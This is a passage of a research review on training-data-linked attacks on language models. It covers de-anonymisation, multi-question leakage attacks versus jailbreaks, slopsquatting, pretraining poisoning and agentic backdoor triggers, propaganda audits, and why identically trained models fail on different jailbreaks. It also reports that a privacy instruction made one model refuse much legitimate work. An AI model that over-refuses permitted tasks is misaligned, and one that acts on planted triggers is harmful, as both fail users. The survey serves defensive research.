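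Lermen's team acknowledges that people who link their accounts publicly are also easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. People who write more are easier to identify too. When the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to match them, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

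Anthropic redacted and published 1,250 real interviews about using AI at work, which give a better idea of the risk to ordinary people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) found matches they could verify for 43 of the interviewees, or 3.4%. Nobody has a full list of the right answers, so the true number may be higher, and some of the matches may be wrong.

### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker can also combine answers to learn something a model would refuse to tell them directly. Suppose a woman's friends won't tell her where they are holding her surprise party. She asks one friend which nearby restaurants can seat thirty people, another which of them open on Mondays, and a third which have no stairs, because her grandmother uses a wheelchair. Only one restaurant fits all three answers, so she learns the location without any friend telling her.

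Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that the usual tests of jailbreaks miss this kind of attack because they judge each reply separately. They propose measuring how much the whole conversation changes what the attacker believes. If p₀ is the probability that the attacker gave to the correct forbidden answer beforehand, and p₁ is the probability afterward, the leakage is

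p₁ × log(p₁/p₀)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief grew proportionally. Multiplying by p₁ gives less weight to growth that leaves the attacker ignorant. Going from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but the first has a leakage of 1.98 and the second only 0.02.

They tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, keeping only questions that a safety filter flagged. A small model, acting as the attacker, asked a larger model a few related questions and used the replies to choose an answer. The filter checked both sides of the conversation. The researchers compared this with PAIR, a jailbreak in which the attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt until the target answers the forbidden question directly.

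| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Related questions | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Related questions | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 |

An attacker who goes from a one-in-four guess to being 81% sure of the right answer has gained about 0.95. Related questions leaked more information in every comparison, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. They also triggered the filter less often. This attack gains a little from every reply, whereas a jailbreak has to get one reply that is both useful and acceptable to the filter.

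Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project, so the test measures access to facts more than practical help. The test also used 2024 models, but the underlying problem should persist in later models, because a model that has learned how facts relate will keep answering innocent questions whose answers help answer forbidden ones.

### Software packages that do not exist

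The model's general knowledge can also harm a user who has asked for nothing improper. Programmers use ready-made software packages, which they install by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone with an email address can add a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

A model learns how software packages are usually named. If many companies publish a package that joins their own name to the word "client", the model will give some probability to a similar name for a company that has never published one. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model for code, notes which packages it invents, and registers malicious software under those names. Programmers who trust the model's suggestions then install it.

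In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured the problem by having 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

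The attack works only if a model invents the same package name again, so Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model repeated the name in all ten runs, and in 39% it never repeated it. Restricting the models to their most likely tokens didn't reduce the errors, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most likely answer rather than a result of random sampling.

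Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. This is close to the rate for commercial models in the earlier study, but the comparison is loose because Spracklen's team also asked each model to list the packages it would need, while Churilov took names only from the code and the installation commands.

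The one open-weight model in the newer test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the closed ones. Smaller models still seem to do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion weights, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Letting them retrieve reference information before answering lowered this to 11.5%.

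All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several companies. The registries' rules prevent anyone from registering some of the names. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, people had registered 25, or about 1%, within six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

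The registrations don't measure how many programmers would fall for the trick. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an earlier trial in which the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. The package received 30,000 downloads in three months, although download counts usually include automated traffic.

### How much the model adds

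The model creates the opportunity for attacks that use invented packages, since a search engine would not normally recommend a package that nobody has mentioned. A patient person with a search engine might manage the other attacks without a model, so the question for those attacks is what the model contributes.

Wen and Li separated a model's own knowledge from what it finds online. They generated 822 fictional interviews from the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They then removed the direct identifiers and asked models to name the person. The best models named the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews when they could search the web, and three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people without searching.

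In nearly half of the cases that one of those models, Kimi K3, got right with search, it looked up the person's name before any search result had shown it. When the researchers repeated the tests without search, Kimi K3 got 81% of these cases right, compared with only 25% of the cases where it had apparently found the name by searching.

So the model's knowledge helps considerably in identifying people, at least those with a public profile. But naming someone without search requires facts about that particular person, so the attack relies partly on stored information, even if the model never repeats a line of its training text. Inferring a stranger's city from their slang is a clearer example of general knowledge helping an attacker.

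*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares language model agents with the method that experts designed for the older Netflix attack. The task was to match a few slightly altered film ratings to one of 1,000 anonymous users. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the expert method. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. The agents' main advantage was needing only a general description of the task.

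Lermen's team similarly concludes that models investigating anonymous accounts use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but make the work far cheaper. Investigating 10,000 people at $1 to $4 each would cost at most $40,000, while an investigator who needed three hours per person would take about 15 years. The lower cost matters most for people whom nobody would have paid to investigate.

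The evidence is weaker for assembled answers. Glukhov's experiment compared the attacking model's beliefs before and after it questioned the larger model, but it gave the attacker no search engine, so some of the measured leakage could be information found in any good textbook. The same formula could measure what the larger model adds beyond search if p₀ were the attacker's belief after an afternoon of searching.

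### Refusing an innocent question

Refusals work best when the user was not seeking the forbidden result. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. Some requests were for ordinary business analysis, and others were to find a named person in the anonymous table. The researchers then added an instruction to protect privacy. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agents did what the user asked.

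| Model and request | Person identified, without → with the instruction | Task score, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary analysis | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| GPT-5, find a named person | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5, ordinary analysis | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Claude 4.5, find a named person | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

Claude 4.5 often identified the person during ordinary analysis without being asked, and the instruction stopped most of this with little downside. When the user did ask for a named person, the instruction also made Claude refuse much of the legitimate work.

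Withholding a name also does not always hide who the person is. In Wen and Li's tests, a similar instruction cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6% on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. But 58% of the replies that withheld the name still described the person in detail, sometimes closely enough for a reader to find them with one search. An attacker can also run an open-weight model without the instruction, and two of the five most accurate models in the study were open-weight.

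To avoid refusals, an attacker can split the work into steps that each look innocent. Lermen's attack consists of summarizing posts, searching for similar profiles and ranking the results. These steps all have everyday uses, so the researchers are pessimistic about whether companies can block the attack.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defense that guarantees low leakage must give up some usefulness. In their simplest version, the model withholds answers at random. If the most revealing answer could leak 1.0 and the developer allows 0.1, the model may reply only 10% of the time. If an attacker can ask ten questions and the developer still allows only 0.1 in total, each question is allowed 0.01, and the model may reply only 1% of the time. A more selective defense could answer unrelated questions as usual, but a chemistry student whose questions resemble an attacker's would still lose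 useful answers.

The guarantee covers the worst possible attacker, but a developer might accept a weaker guarantee, under which the model refuses only when a user's questions start to form a pattern. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that checks on single prompts missed such patterns, while defenses that considered a user's questions together showed promise.

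## The view that unvetted training data lets outsiders shape the model

The attacks described so far exploit whatever a model happened to learn. An attacker who can publish on the web may also be able to choose some of what the model learns. Some security researchers therefore think the basic weakness is that developers lack control over the training data.

Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, argue that attackers can easily poison the public datasets behind base models and that inspecting so much text is impractical. Attackers can also read much of the same data and look for subjects it barely covers. Because an attacker would probably control only a tiny share of the corpus, Debar and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to damage a model overall but feasible to attack one subject or phrase.

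Such an attack works only if the attacker's text gets into the corpus and its effect lasts through the developer's later training. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately.

### Getting text into a corpus

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that web data can change after a dataset's makers list it and before users download it. Many image datasets are too large or legally risky to distribute, so their makers publish a list of web addresses and users download the images themselves, perhaps months or years later. Some of the domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one controls what later users receive from it.

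LAION-400M is a list of links to about 400 million captioned images. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of them, roughly 41,000 images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. To check that people still downloaded images from such lists, the researchers bought a few expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

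A dataset's maker can prevent this by publishing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes. The check also rejects images that someone has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a copy keeps whatever a page contained when the copying program reached it, and the schedule was predictable enough for an attacker to time an edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have slipped changes into 6.5% of the English articles, ignoring the bans and editing limits that would probably stop anyone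 from changing so many. Of the 35 editions they studied in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

Ordinary web pages make up much more of a modern corpus than Wikipedia does, and many of them let strangers post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would reach the training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through the published filters for Olmo 3. About 3.4% of pages had comments, the software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the inserted ones, and 5.5% of the pages that still had them passed the filters. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the corpus is therefore about

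0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Software could do that, but the estimate doesn't account for spam defenses that aren't visible in a saved page, so the real number is probably higher. Online advertisements don't work for this purpose because crawlers don't extract their text.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

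### A number instead of a percentage

Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the corpus. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used 0.1%. If an attack always needed a fixed percentage, larger corpora would be safer because the attacker would have to write more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of data per weight, so larger models got more data, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense. This behavior is fairly harmless,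 and researchers can measure it without further training.

The researchers measured the nonsense by its perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction penalty. A perplexity of 200 means the tokens are about as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely options. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

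The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The table compares this with what an attacker would have to write if the attack needed 0.1% of the corpus.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
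|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

One person could write 250 documents. If the number needed for an attack stays the same as models grow, a larger corpus gives no protection and gives an attacker more places to plant text.

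Zhang and colleagues calculated that edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia articles could have poisoned up to 0.27% of the corpus for an early OLMo model. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens for Olmo 3, so the same fraction of articles would make up at most 0.0026% of its corpus, about a hundredth of the earlier share. Yet that is still 154 million tokens, more than 350 times the number Souly and colleagues needed for their attack.

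The result makes sense for a rare trigger. Only the attacker's documents contain the phrase, so gibberish always follows it in the training data, no matter how much other text the data includes. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

A false claim about a familiar subject, by contrast, has to compete with true ones. If 250 pages in a corpus make a false claim and 10,000 give the correct answer, a model that simply matched those frequencies would give the false answer 2.4% of the time. If only 50 pages gave the correct answer, it would give the false one 83% of the time. The attacker's share of the text on that subject should then matter more than the number of documents, and the figure of 250 may not apply.

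Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. But their largest pretraining run used only about 4% as many tokens as Olmo 3's corpus contains. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger, and they did not test whether any trigger planted in pretraining would survive later stages of training.

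### What survives later training

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then gave the models ordinary supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, including safety examples.

| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger | Effect after later training |
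|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the hidden prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack did, except in the smallest model |
| Favoring a product or a false fact | No | Models favored the attacker's choice more often |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent effect |

The gibberish trigger also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or one million tokens.

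Of the four behaviors, only the planted jailbreak failed, and it is also the only one that safety training directly opposes. This doesn't quite fit the view that safety training is too narrow, because the refusal examples presumably didn't include the trigger, so on that view it should have kept working. But the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when given the trigger, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had too little pretraining to learn anything as complicated as a coherent harmful answer. Hubinger and colleagues had found earlier that safety training did not remove planted triggers, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning, which an outsider usually can't do.

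False preferences seem less durable in Graf and colleagues' newer experiments. They poisoned the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights so that the models would favor one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the largest base model's preference for the attacker's company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the poisoned model preferred that company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

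### From gibberish to harmful actions

A trigger that produces nonsense is mostly a nuisance, but many models now work as agents that can run commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could then change the program without altering the model again.

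The researchers pretrained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them as agents on clean data with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. They compared poison in the form of conversations where an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command against poison in the form of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that the trigger called for the command.

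They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily turn up in an employee's own request. The table shows how often the technical documents worked when they made up 0.1% of the corpus. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

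| Model size | File path with the company's name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The sample conversations were much less effective. In the largest model, they worked on 3.2% of prompts with the file path and on none with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily replaces a habitual way of responding but does little to correct a false belief. If so, a filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the more dangerous poison.

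The headline figure of 92.7% depends heavily on the 32 tries. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, a chance of about 8% would produce it. If some prompts work more often than others, the average chance must be higher. Even an 8% chance is alarming, because the command has to run only once.

These results don't show that 250 documents could plant such a command. At 0.1% of the corpus, the poison was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse. They did not try the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents.

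The effect of model size is also uncertain. Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' study, but in Graf and colleagues' study they kept less of the poison's effect. The variety of the poisoned text may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used 40 short passages in each experiment, repeated thousands of times, whereas Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles. All of these models are tiny compared with the leading commercial ones, so extending either trend very far would be risky.

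### False medical text

A poisoned model can be dangerous even without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues examined what would happen if someone added medical falsehoods to the Pile, a public training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they generated 150,000 false articles within a day. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took only 2,000 articles, harmful content in the models' answers increased by 4.8%.

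According to TechSpot, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information even at this level. The increase over an unpoisoned model is more informative than the total, because unpoisoned models can also get medical questions wrong. Models in the study also became more harmful on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

The usual medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works. The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships.

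They estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much training data, so they assumed that the articles have to make up the same share of the data. That is sensible for false claims, which compete with accurate medical pages, though the study does not seem to have tested it on models that large. Either way, the cost of writing the articles would hardly deter anyone, and getting them past the filters is probably harder.

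### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The best-known suspected attempt to poison models outside a laboratory is a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda. It has about 150 sites, which copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

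In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* goes further and states that the network's articles end up in the training data of major chatbots. They may, but NewsGuard's figure can't establish this, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. A false story could have come from a page the chatbot had found seconds earlier.

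Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, questioned the grooming theory. In Manchester and Bern, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the references to data voids, which are subjects that few reliable pages cover.

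Later audits produced very different numbers. *Дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes a study by the British think tank Demos of claims made by a Russian organization under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

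| Audit | Subject of the questions | Chatbots or models | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Kremlin-linked claims | 4 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organization | 5 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 2 | 70–71% |

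The audits used different questions, models and definitions, so the table can't show whether the problem is growing. It does suggest that the results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits exaggerated the problem because they put too few questions to too few models. They built an automated system to ask many more questions, and found that leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less often than the earlier work had suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's position, they questioned it more than half the time.

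Greene and Shapiro's result describes the average risk better, but the rate could still be high on obscure subjects. Riddle Russia makes a similar point about the earlier audits, arguing that propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. Deliberate seeding and data voids are also compatible explanations, because a propagandist can both create and fill a void by inventing a story that no reputable outlet has covered. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target such voids.

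How the propaganda reaches the answers is still disputed. The later audits point mostly to live search. GDI attributes its results to what the models retrieved, and Demos warns of false material planted on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search. Debar and colleagues distinguish poisoned training data, which changes the model itself, from malicious text that the model processes during use, which affects only that session.

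An auditor could check whether a model got a false story from search or from training by asking the same questions with search turned on and off. If the model repeated the story only with search on, the story must have come from a page it had just found. If it repeated the story with search off, the story could only have come from its training or from a guess prompted by the question. Auditors could estimate how often the model guesses by including stories published after its training data ended, which it can't have learned.

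Propaganda that a chatbot finds through search requires a different remedy from propaganda its model learned in training. A company can immediately block a propaganda site from its chatbot's search results, and GDI proposes a list of sites to exclude. Blocking sites would not remove claims the model had already learned. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious text encountered during use as often more pressing than poisoned training data for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. The audits suggest the same may be true of political propaganda.

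The Pravda network could still have influenced some models through training. Even if only 1% of its 2024 articles passed the filters, that would be 36,000 documents. But many of the articles copy the same sources, so removing duplicates would probably eliminate a large share of them. On well-covered subjects, the rest would compete with a great many accurate pages.

### Evidence from deployed models

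None of the experiments or audits described here confirms that an outsider has changed a deployed model by poisoning its pretraining data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack on two image datasets. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images, and found only one. Its new owner was a speculator who had replaced the images with advertisements.

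The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A planted trigger has no visible effect until someone uses it. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model, and the poisoned models almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. Outsiders also can't search most commercial corpora for suspicious documents.

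The laboratory evidence is much stronger, but no single experiment covers the whole attack. Graf and colleagues followed simulated comments through a real set of filters, then tested the effect of poison by adding controlled amounts directly to the training data. Souly and colleagues used very few poisoned documents but stopped before later training. Hu and colleagues planted a dangerous action that survived later training, but they needed far more documents to do so reliably.

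Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could test real models safely by planting harmless triggers in their own large pretraining runs, in different amounts, and checking which ones still work in the finished model.

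## Does the training data decide which attacks work?

All four views trace attacks to the pretraining text. If that text decides which attacks work, two models with the same pretraining text and safety training should be vulnerable to the same attacks.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested whether the training data decides which jailbreaks work, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They found that identically trained models often fail on different prompts, and that changing the corpus as well adds little to that difference.

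### The experiment

Each pretraining run starts with random weights and reads the documents in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both. The experiment started from DataDecide, a public collection of models with 1 billion weights. It covers 25 data recipes, corpora that differ in their sources, filtering or removal of duplicates. For each recipe, the experiment used three base models, trained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds.

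The researchers gave all 75 base models the same safety training, a public combination of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. They did this twice per model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. After discarding jailbreak prompts that closely matched the training examples, they sent each model 3,212 prompts from public test sets. They collected 20 replies to each prompt from each model, about 9.6 million in total, and another model labeled each reply as a refusal or not.

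Each model now had a list of 3,212 rates, one for each prompt, giving the share of replies that were not refusals. If the same prompts tend to work on two models, their lists are highly correlated. But 20 replies give only a rough rate. A prompt that truly works half the time will often come out at 40% or 60%, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To remove this noise, Chang and colleagues used a standard correction:

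corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the raw correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, which measure how well each model's rates agree with a repeat measurement. The researchers estimated the reliabilities by comparing each model's odd-numbered replies with its even-numbered ones. If both reliabilities are 0.945, a raw correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.984.

### Same text, different weaknesses

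The table compares pairs of models that share a base model, pairs that share only a data recipe, and pairs that share neither.

| Measure | Same base model | Same data, separate runs | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
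| A 10- to 20-point lead of one jailbreak template over another is reversed | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

A separate pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the training data lowers it by only another 0.032. The separate run has the larger effect in all 25 recipes.

The best attack also changes from one training run to another. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data in separate runs, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a base model. Some of these changes must be noise, because each template was tested on only 5 to 24 prompts, and templates of nearly equal strength can easily swap places.

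Even so, most of what makes a jailbreak prompt work is the same in every model. By a rough calculation, the part common to all 150 models accounts for 77.9% of the variation in the rates, the pretraining run for 17.3%, the data recipe for 3.2% and the order of the safety examples for 1.6%. This assumes that each model's list of rates is a sum of independent parts, and that the correlation between two models equals the share of the variation that comes from parts they have in common.

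The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run, so an attacker loses little by practicing on a model other than the target. The difference between runs matters more to a tester who wants to know which prompts a particular model will fail on, because results from an earlier run don't perfectly predict results from a new one.

### How often a model fails

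The data recipe has a larger effect on a model's overall failure rate. It accounted for 49% of the variance, compared with 32% for the base model within a recipe and 19% for the order of the safety examples. But the 95% intervals are wide, from 12% to 70% for the recipe and from 16% to 59% for the base model. The experiment is good evidence that the recipe affects how often a model fails, but it can't establish that the recipe matters more than the base model.

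This uncertainty affects anyone who compares corpora by training one model on each. When Chang and colleagues compared recipes using one model from each, they got a different order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes' averages differed from one another.

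### Why identical training gives different results

To find out whether the seed was responsible, the researchers pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed. The new runs started from the same weights and used the same documents in the same order. They still diverged from the original, because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training. The finished models from these same-seed runs had an average corrected correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs of that recipe with different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights or only the document order made no detectable difference.

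A likely explanation is that the training examples largely determine how a model treats plain requests but allow many ways of treating disguised ones. For one recipe, separate runs had a correlation of 0.890 on plain harmful requests and 0.814 on jailbreaks. When the researchers subtracted each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty from the results, the gap between models with the same base model and models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So runs seem to differ especially in which requests a given template works for.

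If this explanation is right, the theory of mismatched generalization could correctly identify where a model is vulnerable without predicting which prompts will work. The training data leaves a gap, and random variation in the training run affects what the model does there. The results are also compatible with the view that a model still assigns some probability to harmful text, since that view predicts that some prompt will work, not that the same prompt will work on every model.

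The run affects the rates strongly enough to be identified from them alone. Chang and colleagues used the list of rates to match all 75 models from one round of safety training to the model from the other round with the same base model. Fifty random prompts were enough to do this 98% of the time. The same method identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in 24 of 50 cases (48%), compared with the 4% expected by chance, so the data also affects the rates, but less than the run does.

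### What the corpora had in common

The small effect of data may partly reflect how similar the recipes were. All 25 come from five families of public corpora (C4, DCLM, Dolma, Falcon and FineWeb), which consist largely of web text. If models learn roughly the same things from every broad web corpus, swapping one corpus for another won't show how much those things matter. Much of the 77.9% common to all the models could come from text the corpora share, though the models also had the same safety training and nearly the same design.

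Training on safety text can help a model keep refusing harmful requests after later tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) copied one partly trained model and finished training each copy on a different set of 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount already used in training. One copy got ordinary web pages, and another got safety text, in which harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers came with critiques or revisions. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference tuning on general-purpose examples then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy.

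Ending the training with mathematics, educational text or writing about values gave little or no such protection. The safety text also had to come last, and its benefit almost disappeared when it made up a very small share of the training. Because the copies shared nearly all of their pretraining, chance differences between training runs are a less likely explanation here. But Lu and colleagues tested mostly plain harmful requests, so their result is about how often a model refuses, not which jailbreaks work on it.

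Chang and colleagues' conclusion also applies only to jailbreaks. Training data does determine which passages an attacker can extract, since a model can't memorize a passage it wasn't trained on. Poisoning likewise depends on what the attacker added to the corpus.

### Small models and public safety data

The effect of the training run might shrink in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained on the same data with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike across seeds, while the smallest models' did not. But their largest model had only 410 million weights.

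Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. The more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. The errors were in answering multiple-choice questions and rating résumés, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks.

In Chang and colleagues' results, the gap between models with the same base model and models from separate runs does not shrink steadily with size. For one recipe, it was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes are too few to predict the gap for a model hundreds of times larger.

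The safety training is another limitation. Replacing its safety examples with other public ones left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. But leading developers also train against attacks that no public dataset contains. This training might remove much of the variation between runs, or it might fix the weaknesses that runs share and leave mainly those specific to one run.

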